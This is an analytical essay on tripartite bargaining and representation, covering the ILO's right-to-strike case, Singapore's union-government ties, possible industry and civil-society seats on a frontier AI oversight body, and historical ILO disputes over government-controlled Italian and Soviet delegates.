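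Under the ILO's constitution, disputes about the meaning of a convention go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In 2013 the employers relied on this rule to argue that the experts had no power to interpret conventions. Ten years later the employers opposed the workers' request to go to the court. The International Organisation of Employers' *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* explains that employers acknowledged a right to strike but wanted the ILO's three groups to settle its scope and limits among themselves.

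The workers had only 14 of the 56 votes on the Governing Body, so they needed government support. Third World Network reports that 36 governments backed their request. The workers had originally wanted to ask about the experts' authority as well, but the resolution that the Governing Body voted to adopt on 10 November 2023 left that question out.

The Court invited six organisations, including the ITUC and the International Organisation of Employers, to submit arguments alongside states. One participant urged the judges not to answer, arguing that they would be deciding a dispute between employers and workers without the consent of both, which would endanger social dialogue. The judges replied that the parties had already made sustained efforts to settle the matter, and that the Court could not speculate about the effects of its opinion. They also rejected an argument that the convention's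 drafting history deserved special weight because it recorded negotiations among the three groups, and interpreted the convention like any other treaty.

On 21 May 2026 the Court decided by ten votes to four that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The majority reasoned that a strike is one of the "activities" through which a union defends its members, and found support in the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies and in regional human rights treaties. Judge Peter Tomka, who dissented, thought the convention protected how organisations form and run themselves but not particular forms of economic action, according to Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*.

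The court's opinion settled only part of the dispute, although UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) described the dispute as settled. The opinion carries great weight but is not legally binding. The judges also declined to define the content or limits of the right to strike, which employers had wanted to negotiate. The Governing Body was due to consider the follow-up in November.

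Each side tied the ILO's reputation to the result. The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike* reported that a lawyer for the employers told the judges the case "goes to the credibility of the entire international labour system". After winning, the ITUC (2026) welcomed the opinion for restoring credibility to that system.

The employers' and workers' groups met the six conditions about as well as any parties could. They were organised, had long acted independently, and could each penalise the other for refusing. Dialogue still failed on this question for more than a decade. One likely reason is that strikes are the workers' main way of putting pressure on employers, so a concession would have weakened them in every later negotiation. Employers, meanwhile, did not want to accept a rule they had never voted for. The ILO needed a court and a majority vote to move on, which suggests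 that even strong parties need some way to settle disputes they cannot resolve themselves. The breakdown was limited, however, since the same groups negotiated Convention No. 193 on platform work while the Court was considering the case.

### Singapore's unions and the ruling party

In Singapore, unions, employers and the government have worked together for decades, although the unions are close to the party in power. The union movement split in 1961. The authorities later banned the left-wing federation and arrested its leaders, and the rival National Trades Union Congress (NTUC) became dominant. By 2017 it oversaw 58 unions. The NTUC has formal links with the People's Action Party (PAP), which has governed since independence. *Recalling Singapore's forgotten unions* (Asia Times, 2017) reports that the prime minister stressed the importance of preserving their "symbiotic relationship" that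 year. *Reaffirming the PAP-NTUC symbiotic relationship* (Ng, 2022) describes the NTUC's secretary-general speaking to party and union members at an event at party headquarters.

Singapore has ratified ILO Convention No. 144, on consultation, but not Convention No. 87, on freedom of association. Its main forum for discussing pay is the National Wages Council, which the government set up in 1972 because it feared that unchecked collective bargaining would push wages up too fast. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Tripartism in Wage Negotiation* traces the idea for the council to Albert Winsemius, an economic adviser to the government.

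Ethos' *The Future of Tripartism in Singapore* (2012), an article from the country's Civil Service College, describes an exchange in which workers accept wage moderation in return for growth and jobs, businesses get skilled labour at competitive rates, and the government sets national goals and provides resources. The article credits tripartism with helping Singapore through the 2008 financial crisis. Employment rose from 2.95 million in 2008 to 2.99 million in 2009, and the economy grew by 14.5 per cent in 2010. These figures are weak evidence that tripartism made the difference, because manufacturing drove most of the 2010 growth and the article compares Singapore only with the United States, Britain and the EU, which differ from it in many other ways.

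The parties also meet constantly, in councils, committees and working groups. HSEU, a Singaporean healthcare union, writes that they "don't always agree, but they always engage", and contrasts this with countries where such parties meet only in a crisis. Frequent meetings can make deliberation easier, because people learn about each other's problems before they commit to positions. A union leader with friends in the ruling party may also hear about a policy early enough to change it, whereas an independent critic would hear about it only after it was announced.

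Critics doubt that the NTUC is really separate from the government. Ethos quotes the scholar Michael Barr, who called Singapore's unions "primarily, arms of government" that help the state control labour for the benefit of business. The Ethos article argues that the NTUC supported growth voluntarily, because growth also served workers. On either account, the unions would usually agree with the government, so their agreement cannot show which is correct. Ayres and Braithwaite had the same trouble telling cooperation from capture.

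The most concrete complaint is about pay. *Trust and the commitment to fairness* (2011), a commentary, relays the criticism that wages are cut quickly but take far longer to restore. Its example is employers' contributions to workers' compulsory savings accounts, which had not fully returned to 20 per cent of pay. Ethos records that real wage growth slowed from 5.3 per cent in 2000 to 2.7 per cent in 2010. Over the same decade, the average income of the richest fifth of households rose from 10.1 to 12.9 times that of the poorest fifth. Global competition and other factors can also increase inequality, so the unions' closeness to the government may explain only a little of this rise, but a federation committed to moderation was poorly placed to resist it.

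Cleaners did particularly badly because companies that outsourced cleaning chose the cheapest bids, which kept wages down. By the early 2010s, low pay had become a serious policy concern. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy describes the response, which was another three-party group with members from government, unions, cleaning companies and their customers. The system could respond to a problem, but it did so only after cleaners' wages had stagnated.

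Some workers took their demands elsewhere. In June 2011 an online group for unemployed professionals organised a public forum, where participants called for a minimum wage and a review of the country's pro-business tripartism. Ethos suggested that the NTUC might eventually have to consider the possibility of a rival union. The NTUC was already becoming more assertive, and had talked openly about limiting the number of foreigners in white-collar jobs. Competition may have given it a reason to listen to workers that its official status had not.

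*Tripartism in S'pore works* (2023), published in the ruling party's magazine, Petir, defends the absence of strikes. It argues that strikes rarely sustain higher wages without higher productivity, and that the government balances the interests of unions and employers "objectively". The argument about productivity may be right, but it does not explain how a union could object if the government favoured employers. Devan Nair, a former head of the NTUC, went further and argued that the right to organise in rich countries resulted from growth rather than causing it. Even if that is true, it is hard to find out whether workers agree with the people who speak for them when they lack that right.

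### Which conditions are necessary?

Lasting bargains seem to require parties that are organised and can speak for their members. The ILO's employers could halt supervision because they acted as a group, and Singapore's wage restraint depended on a federation that could get its unions to accept it. The parties also need some shared interests. Those in Singapore had economic growth to share, while the ILO's groups had little room to compromise on strikes and made almost no progress until they went to court.

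Bargaining also seems to require the power to harm the other side's interests, but that power does not have to come from strikes. Singapore's workers vote, and a political party that promises jobs and industrial peace has reasons to keep them reasonably content. Votes probably exert weaker pressure than strikes, because voters can punish a government only at elections and have to weigh pay against every other issue. The pressure may be especially weak for a small group such as cleaners. Deliberation can happen without such pressure, but the weaker party then depends on the stronger one's goodwill.

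If the aim is to reach agreements and keep the peace, full independence and free association seem helpful but not necessary, since Singapore has managed both without fully meeting either condition. They matter much more for working out what an agreement means. When an independent union accepts a pay cut, its members' chosen representatives have probably decided that the alternative was worse. A union close to the ruling party might accept the same cut for the same reason, or because the party wanted it to. A body that helps government and industry coordinate could perhaps work despite that uncertainty, but a body meant to check the government could not rely on a participant that the government might be directing.

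## Who could hold the industry and civil-society seats for frontier AI?

The labs already have an association that could nominate delegates, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Membership* page lists six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its safety guidelines, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. Civil society has no comparable association. Its largest organisations, the unions, know little about testing models, and the groups with that expertise have few or no members.

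### Who speaks for the industry?

The Frontier Model Forum's members can agree on technical rules. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the seriousness of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and had no common scale to settle the matter. Late that year, the Forum published one in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which describes scores for how much a jailbreak adds to a user's abilities, how many tasks it unlocks, and how easily people can find and use it.

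Executives from five of the six members praised the framework in the announcement, but nobody from Meta did. That omission alone is weak evidence that Meta objects, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. A Forum delegate might therefore accept a testing rule that Meta then refuses to follow.

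Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members of the Forum, although in July TechCentral described xAI as the only major lab that had not joined. The year's other arrangements involved different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that belong to the Forum, are helping to found the Standards Authority, and signed both the White House accord and the Paris call.

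The labs are also rivals that depend on one another. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power, and Musk said SpaceX might need the capacity back, according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. Amazon, a fellow member of the Forum, employed the researchers whose jailbreak led to the June ban on Anthropic's models. A lab's delegate could use a safety vote to delay a competitor, or could avoid criticising a supplier. Excluding rivals from votes on a particular model would leave almost nobody in the industry group, so it would be simpler to have the group vote on general rules and the body's staff decide on individual models.

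A trade association could hold the seats instead, but it might defend the position of its most reluctant member. Alvaro Bedoya, then a privacy scholar at Georgetown University, saw this happen in US government talks on facial recognition. He said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies turned the technology on only for customers who opted in, while their associations argued for weaker protection.

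Smaller firms and open-source developers have different interests from the labs. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the UN Security Council in September that the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, including between large companies and everyone else, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, also argues that broad access makes AI more secure. A lab that runs its models on its own servers could tolerate a rule that let regulators recall a dangerous model, but an open developer could not comply, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

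Start-ups that build products on the labs' models mostly need low prices and reliable access. These firms would outvote the labs if every AI company had one vote, but the labs would always win if votes depended on computing power. Separate seats for labs, open developers and business customers would avoid both results, although the body would still have to decide how many seats each group gets.

### The government's leverage over the labs

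The US government has several ways to hurt the labs, even though it does not choose their executives. One is export controls, which it used on 12 June to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred foreign users, including the company's own foreign employees, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

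The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its models before release and assign research teams to keep them in line with government priorities. Bove also thought a hostile administration could obstruct the company's planned share listing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. It therefore now also has public shareholders who would lose money if officials switched off its models again. The R Street Institute, a think tank quoted by TechCentral, warned that the government could use the same order against any lab that became inconvenient.

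Officials can also use military contracts to put pressure on AI companies. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under a different rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

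The contracts are small by the labs' standards. xAI's Pentagon contract is worth up to $200 million, less than five days of payments under Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. The threat to a lab's other business probably matters more than losing the contract.

Officials have also pressured the labs over whether to slow development, one of the most important questions an oversight body might face. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, recounts that President Trump threatened the labs with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. The morning after companies signed the White House accord, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into several of them. Days later the president appointed him to the AI task force. A lab's delegate who favours a slowdown might still vote against one to protect the company.

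Even under these pressures, the labs would still choose their own delegates and sometimes defy officials, so the government would not control their seats. According to Politico reporting cited by Bove, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company also challenged the Pentagon in two courts. A law setting up an oversight body could help by forbidding officials to use contracts or export orders to punish a delegate's vote. The California ruling suggests that some judges would be willing to enforce such a ban, though proving the motive for a national security decision could take years.

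### Four kinds of civil-society group

Civil-society groups are less exposed to export orders, but each kind lacks something useful for an oversight body. The table lists their typical features, though individual groups vary.

| Candidates | Members | Expertise | Main funding | Ways to impose costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Large numbers, who elect their leaders | Jobs and workplaces | Members' dues | Strikes and bargaining |
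| Consumer and rights groups | Some have paying supporters, who rarely set policy | Law, privacy and discrimination | Donations and foundations | Lawsuits and campaigns |
| AI safety non-profits | Few or none | Testing and studying frontier models | Foundations and large donors | Publishing findings and refusing to work with a lab |
| Groups from poorer countries | Varies widely | Local languages, laws and harms | Often foreign foundations | Pressure on their own governments |

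Unions can stop work, as Hollywood writers did for 148 days in 2023, winning limits on how studios could use AI. But the strike hurt the studios, which buy AI, and no frontier lab was a party to the agreement. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, so unions also represent only part of the public.

Consumer and rights groups represent people in roles such as patient, tenant and parent, and the best of them can seriously harm a lab through lawsuits. Safety non-profits would understand a lab's test results most easily, but a lab can ignore a critical report if its customers do not care. Groups from poorer countries may notice harms that testers in California miss, such as a model that gives worse medical advice in Hausa than in English. These groups usually have little power over American labs because their governments have little.

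### Money from the labs and their investors

Some of the expertise in the table depends on industry funding. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from four labs and several philanthropists. The Forum announced grants to outside researchers in April 2024 and December 2025. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy to train teachers in AI.

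Other money comes from people with shares in the labs. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the best-known private funders of AI safety work, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the November valuation, 0.1 per cent of the company was worth $1.3 billion, so a few donors with small stakes could outspend most existing safety groups.

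A grant does not prove that the donor directs the group. Tallinn, for example, has also funded people who want the labs to stop building frontier models. Still, a non-profit that gets most of its budget from Anthropic shareholders would be an awkward choice to judge Anthropic's models, or a rule that would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. The oversight body could require candidates to publish the names of their large donors and those donors' holdings in labs. It could also use a compulsory fee on the labs to pay for its civil-society members' technical staff.

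### Disagreements over which risks come first

Civil-society groups might vote differently because of their priorities, not only because of money. At the Security Council, Amodei stressed biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI. An essay in IPS Journal criticized the meeting for leaving out AI's effects on jobs, inequality and young people's mental health, and argued that some of these could be just as serious as losing control. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* includes rules for AI agents, preparing workers, and national control over AI, but not biological weapons.

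This disagreement matters when the budget is limited. Suppose the body can afford to test whether a model helps people make a pathogen or to study whether it discriminates against job applicants, but not both. A safety non-profit would probably choose the first and a civil-rights group the second. If civil society had only one seat, whoever chose its holder would largely decide civil society's position.

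The groups agree more readily on how oversight should work. The September letter on embedded evaluators drew support from both Geoffrey Hinton, who warns about losing control of AI, and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for research on bias in facial recognition. The holders of several civil-society seats could therefore support a common position on access and incident reports even if they disagreed about what to test.

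### An independence test for two candidates

The candidates range from the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation in the United States, to METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models. The test below checks whether a government or a lab could control a candidate. Its one-tenth limit on income is arbitrary, but low enough that a group could lose that money and survive.

| Question | AFL-CIO | METR |
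|---|---|---|
| Do people outside government and the labs choose its leaders? | Yes. Delegates from its member unions elect them. | Yes. Its own board is responsible for them, and it has no mass membership. |
| Does less than a tenth of its income come from governments, labs and their large shareholders? | Yes for the federation, which relies on payments from member unions. | It has said that labs do not pay for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models. The answer depends on its donors' shareholdings. |
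| Could it still do its work if a government or lab stopped cooperating? | Mostly. | No. It needs the labs' models and records. |
| Has it publicly criticised a government or lab that could hurt it? | Yes. It sued the federal government in 2025. | Partly. It published findings about OpenAI but worried about discouraging future access. |

The AFL-CIO does better, with some qualifications. Its overseas arm, the Solidarity Center, has relied mainly on US government grants. In March 2025 President Trump ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies, which weakened several member unions. The federation also regularly endorses Democratic candidates for president. It does so freely, but under a Democratic administration outsiders might wonder whether its delegate was too friendly to the government.

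METR's third answer is its weakest, but a legal right of access would largely fix that. The law could not give METR members of its own, though, or quickly give the AFL-CIO a team that knows how to test a model for deception. The federation could hold the seat and hire METR or a similar group as its technical adviser.

### Two talks that lost their civil-society side

Independent groups can also leave if they think a body is wasting their time. In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, invited companies and privacy advocates to write a voluntary code for facial recognition. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* lists proposals from both sides, including an ethical framework from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and recommendations from a biometrics trade association.

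After 16 months, all nine advocates who had taken part throughout walked out. Their joint statement, EFF's *Privacy Advocates Statement on NTIA Facial Recognition Process* (2015), says that industry representatives could not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need a person's permission. They did not agree even in what the advocates considered the easiest case, where a company nobody has heard of identifies people by name as they walk down a public street. In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015), Grant, of the Consumer Federation of America, blamed the lack of incentives, saying that companies had no reason to accept anything that might limit their business.

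After the walkout, the NTIA said it was disappointed but signalled that it would continue the talks, according to Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*. Proskauer's *NTIA Multistakeholder Process Finalizes General Privacy Guidelines for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) reports that the remaining participants agreed on guidelines a year later. In U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), the advocates objected that the guidelines merely "encouraged" companies to "consider" questions such as whether people had agreed to take part.

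The advocates could not block the result, unlike the ILO's employers, whose refusal to cooperate in 2012 halted a committee. Under chamber voting, the NTIA could not have finished the code without the advocates. They could still sue. The ACLU, one of the nine, sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI in 2020 under an Illinois law that requires consent. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database of faces to most private companies across the United States. The settlement placed a binding limit on one company, which 16 months of talks had not done.

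In the other exit, the digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, about a year after joining, even though civil-society groups made up more than half of the Partnership's 100-plus members. Access Now wrote that it had learned from the discussions but had not found that they changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership's output to match that position.

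The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing industry practice takes time. In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Lyons pointed to companies' participation in a project to detect deepfakes, but declined to name those that had taken part in its work on fairness. Without names, outsiders had little way to check whether that work had changed anything. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, had paused sales of facial recognition to American police that June, during mass protests, according to the same article. Outside pressure may have done more than the Partnership to change company practice, although the timing alone cannot prove it.

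Access Now's departure was less damaging than the NTIA walkout because other rights groups stayed. The chief executive of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had left the NTIA talks, sits on the Partnership's current policy committee. A group that wants a ban may have good reason to leave a body that works by consensus, while one that wants better safeguards may find it worth staying.

### Who was heard in 2026

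The February AI summit in New Delhi gave civil society more opportunity to take part than earlier summits had. India's government set up working groups and expert groups beforehand and put civil-society sessions on the main programme. One side event drew more than 400 people from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups. But Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that organisers did not admit civil society on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

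Hickok and colleagues, who helped organise that side event, want a larger role for groups like their own, but their complaint is specific. They say civil society could speak in sessions but had little part in setting the agenda or writing the declaration, which more than 90 countries signed. The declaration endorsed multi-stakeholder cooperation but created no way to check whether anyone kept their voluntary promises. Each host also designs its own process, so a small group from Kenya or Brazil cannot plan or raise money far ahead. The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027, where travel may be harder for such groups to afford.

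The Security Council meeting of 23 September was narrower. Its four invited speakers were Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and the heads or founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The IPS Journal essay points out that no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke, apart from member states' representatives. The Council could have invited the panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa.

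Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Altman told the meeting that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments should help shape them. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body. No consumer group was present, though one could have asked Altman what the public should do when its own government opposes such a body.

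### Ways to fill the seats

Governments made most of the selections in New Delhi and New York. Appointment is quick, and it lets an official who wants a balanced group choose, for example, a union leader, a cryptographer and a patients' advocate. It is also the easiest method to abuse, since a government can leave out the group most likely to oppose it. Abuse would be harder if groups nominated their own candidates and governments had to explain any rejection.

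Elected delegates have a stronger claim to represent people. Union members already elect their leaders, so a union federation could fill a workers' seat with few new election procedures. But nobody has a list of the people affected by AI, and a worldwide vote among more than a billion users would be expensive and easy to manipulate. Registered organisations could vote instead, but a lab might then fund new groups that favour it. Rules on a group's age, membership size and funding would reduce that risk, though they would also exclude some legitimate new groups.

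Under self-selection, anyone interested can join. The NTIA talks worked roughly this way, and companies could more easily pay someone to attend for 16 months than civil-society groups could. A voluntary body can still get a reasonable mix of members if it tries. The Partnership on AI's policy committee has 20 members, including people from Apple, Google, Microsoft and several rights groups. But it has no union official, and only one member is from an organisation based in Latin America or Africa (Argentina's Asociación por los Derechos Civiles).

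Selecting citizens at random prevents governments and labs from choosing the individual members. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly used 99 randomly chosen members to consider abortion law, and in a 2018 referendum voters approved the change it recommended. A group that large is more likely than a small one to reflect majority opinion. Austin cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI. If three randomly chosen Americans held the civil-society seats, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that most of them did not share that view. In an assembly of 99, the chance would be about 8 per cent.

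Whoever runs a citizens' assembly can still influence it by choosing the experts who brief it. Its members would be well placed to decide how much risk a model may pose to the public, but their work stops when the assembly ends, so they would find it much harder to notice eight months later that a lab had stopped sending complete incident reports. Unions, rights groups and safety non-profits have permanent staff who could notice this. A body might therefore use an assembly to set its limits on risk and give these organisations the seats responsible for supervising the labs from week to week.

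## What happened at the ILO when governments controlled other parties' seats?

The ILO's founders gave the Conference the power to reject a delegate whom a government had chosen improperly. The Conference has very rarely used that power, even though governments as different as Fascist Italy's and the Soviet Union's have put their own people in seats meant for workers or employers.

### How to challenge a delegate

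The ILO waits for an objection before checking whether a government chose its employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations. The objection usually comes from a union or employers' association that the government passed over.

Objections go to a Credentials Committee made up of a government delegate, an employer and a worker. Windmuller's *Soviet Employers in the ILO* describes the rules that applied from 1952. The committee first decided whether it could accept the objection. If all three members thought it could not, the matter ended, and if they disagreed, the Conference decided. The committee then considered whether the government had broken the rule. Any one member could propose excluding the delegate, but the Conference had to agree by two-thirds of the votes cast.

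The two-thirds requirement leaves the decision largely to governments. With today's membership and every delegate voting, an exclusion supported by all the employer and worker delegates would still need 125 government votes. Governments have a reason to withhold those votes, because each chooses its own country's delegation and may one day face an objection.

Losing a challenge could also do lasting harm. A 1932 rule required the committee to refuse any objection based on facts the Conference had already considered and dismissed. A group with a strong case therefore had to consider when to bring it.

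The first serious dispute was about what "most representative" means. In 1921 the largest Dutch union federation objected that its government had agreed on a worker delegate with several smaller federations, which together had more members. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, upheld the government's choice in 1922, which gave other governments some freedom to choose between unions. After the Second World War the French government passed over the CGT, a communist-led federation that claimed 80 per cent of organised workers. According to *What is the substance of tripartism in the international labour organisation?* (1977), the government argued that the CGT's rivals together had slightly more members. Both governments could avoid the union they liked least, although neither controlled the delegate it sent.

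Some challenges worked even though the delegate was not excluded. Workers objected to Japan's worker delegate at four of the first five Conferences. In 1924 the Japanese government let unions choose the delegate, and nobody expressly contested the choice that year.

### Fascist Italy's worker delegate

Mussolini's government brought Italy's unions under its control. Joyner's *The United States' Withdrawal from the ILO* explains that fascist theory put the nation above the separate interests of workers and employers, so a delegate who accepted it could hardly argue for the workers. From 1923 onwards, the workers' group challenged Italy's worker delegate at every Conference and lost every time.

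Government and employer delegates together defeated these challenges, arguing that Italy had no other workers' organisation for the government to consult. This was nearly true, because the regime had crushed the alternatives. The constitution's phrase "if such organizations exist" makes sense for a country where workers have not yet organised, and governments such as Persia's and Siam's used the lack of organisations to explain why they sent incomplete delegations. In Italy, the phrase protected a government that had destroyed the organisations itself, and it meant that a regime could make its delegate more secure by suppressing independent unions more thoroughly.

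Delegates still used this argument after Mussolini's death, applying it to Franco's Spain as late as 1956. In 1961, the Credentials Committee said that it had no jurisdiction over objections concerning Portugal, another dictatorship.

Employers may also have had a practical reason to protect the Italian delegate, since his exclusion would have cost the Italian employer a vote.

The workers' group also refused to nominate the Italian delegates to Conference committees, which do much of the negotiating. In 1925 the employers suggested a way around this refusal, and in 1932 the Conference adopted a rule on committee places with the employers' support. The workers protested that the rule violated each group's right to run its own affairs (Jacobson, 1960, *The USSR and ILO*).

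After another defeat that year, the workers' main spokesman, the French union leader Léon Jouhaux, told the Conference he hoped the Soviet Union would one day join and send the directors of its great industrial institutions as employer delegates. He predicted that the employers would reject them, and that the workers could then treat the employers as they had treated the workers. H. C. Oersted, a Danish employer, replied that his group would accept a Russian employer if he was a genuine one.

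### A Soviet official in the employers' seat

The Soviet Union joined the League of Nations in 1934, which made it a member of the ILO. It sent only a government delegate to the 1935 Conference. In June 1936 it added a worker delegate, whom the workers' group welcomed, although Soviet unions were no more independent of the state than Italian ones.

The Soviet employer, Alfred Kaulin, arrived in October at two Conferences on shipping. He ran the central maritime services department of the Soviet water transport ministry. Most of the other employers there were shipowners with little experience of ILO procedure. If they challenged Kaulin and lost, they might weaken a later challenge by more experienced colleagues, so they asked the Governing Body to consider the question. Their chairman set out the objections in a letter.

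The shipowners doubted that Kaulin's post made him an employer in the constitution's sense. As far as they knew, Moscow had appointed him without consulting any Russian employers. If he was really a government official, they wrote, "the whole balance of voting in the Conference is upset". His government would have three votes instead of two, or four if it also directed the worker delegate.

Harold Butler, the ILO's director, offered to have the secretariat study the matter. Its note, ready in February 1937, firmly supported the Soviet position. The secretariat argued that an employer is whoever performs an employer's function, and that a state can do this just as a private owner can, provided people can tell the state apart from the government. The government represented the whole community, while the state also included services such as railways. A state official could therefore be an employer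 without being a government delegate under another name.

The secretariat's argument about employers had some merit, since many countries had state railways whose managers hired and paid people just as private managers did. But it did not answer the shipowners' worry about votes. The manager of a democratic country's state railway could probably oppose the transport minister in Geneva and keep the job, while a Soviet manager who defied the government in 1937, during Stalin's purges, might have lost much more than a job.

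When the Governing Body debated the note in May, Oersted called the distinction between state and government "subtle and interesting" but rejected it. He argued that the founders had used the term "non-Government" delegates because they wanted people free of government direction. Jouhaux said he was surprised to hear employers using arguments they had voted down for years. He added that many employer delegates were paid officials of trade associations who had never run a business, whereas the Russians at least managed enterprises. The Soviet member, Boris Markus, said calmly that his country would not change its economic system to suit the ILO.

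A month later the Soviet Union sent another employer delegate, Nicolas Andreev, the director of a Moscow textile factory. The employers offered not to challenge him if the Conference would have the Governing Body ask the Permanent Court for its opinion. The Conference asked the Governing Body only to study the problem and take whatever steps it thought appropriate. Windmuller thinks the employers accepted this because a formal challenge would have failed. Jouhaux was the worker member of the Credentials Committee that year, and he would probably have been glad to remind the full Conference about Italy.

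### The votes of 1938

Oersted then persuaded the Governing Body to send the question to its Standing Orders Committee. The Governing Body had 16 government members, eight employers and eight workers, but its committees gave the three groups equal numbers. Employers therefore had five of the 15 votes on the Standing Orders Committee and needed only three more for a majority.

On 31 January 1938, the committee voted on whether the Governing Body should ask the Court if Andreev's nomination had followed the rules.

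| Group | For asking the Court | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 0 | 5 |
| Employers | 5 | 0 |
| Workers | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

The two workers who sided with the employers were Corneille Mertens of Belgium and Charles Schurch of Switzerland. Mertens remembered that the employers had not supported the workers' own challenges, but he thought their claim was legitimate. Carter Goodrich, the American government's member, later recalled a more personal motive. He said Mertens was passionately anti-communist, partly because his daughter had married a communist. The workers from Sweden, Britain and the United States voted with the governments.

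A few days later the Governing Body met in private and accepted the committee's advice by 20 votes to 8. Members talked less about the constitution than about the danger of war. Germany had left the ILO, Italy had just announced it would leave, and Western governments saw the Soviet Union as a possible ally against Hitler. Ernest Mahaim, a Belgian who had helped design the ILO in 1919, conceded that the question would have to go to the Court eventually, but he thought this was the wrong time.

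The governments gained little by their caution. The Governing Body gave up a legal ruling to keep the Soviet Union as a member, but no Soviet representative had attended its meetings since before October 1937, and the Soviet Union sent nobody to the 1938 Conference. Windmuller suggests that it may have decided to stop taking part as early as the summer of 1937. The League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland.

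### Why employers and workers did not help each other

Revenge was part of the reason. The employers had voted for Italy's delegates for years, and Windmuller has no doubt that some workers' leaders wanted to retaliate. High unemployment and bitter industrial relations also pushed the groups apart. Most of the workers' representatives were socialists, whose parties were then forming alliances with communists against fascism, and a campaign against a Soviet delegate could have damaged those alliances.

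The workers also distrusted courts. The Permanent Court had ruled against the complaining union in the Dutch case, the only credentials case to reach it. The employers expected to lose any vote at the Conference, so a court was their best chance. By 2023, in the dispute over the right to strike, the two groups had swapped positions.

A deal could have helped both sides. Together they had ten of the 15 votes in the Standing Orders Committee and 16 of the 32 in the Governing Body, where they would have needed only one government's vote to send the case to the Court. They would still have needed many governments' votes to exclude anyone from the Conference, but a ruling in their favour would have made it harder for those governments to refuse.

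The employers and the workers needed each other's help at different times. In 1923 no Soviet employer had appeared, and the employers could see nothing to gain by voting against the Italian delegate. When they needed the workers' support in 1936, they had already spent 13 years giving the workers reasons to refuse it.

### The Soviet Union returns

The dispute began again in 1954, when the Soviet Union rejoined and sent the director of an electrical plant as its employer delegate. The US Chamber of Commerce reported on that year's Conference under the title "Communists Infiltrate I.L.O." Employers from market economies argued that Soviet managers lacked the decision-making freedom that defines a private business. Their attempts to bar these delegates failed, as they had in the 1930s. The secretariat had learned to be careful and took no formal position this time.

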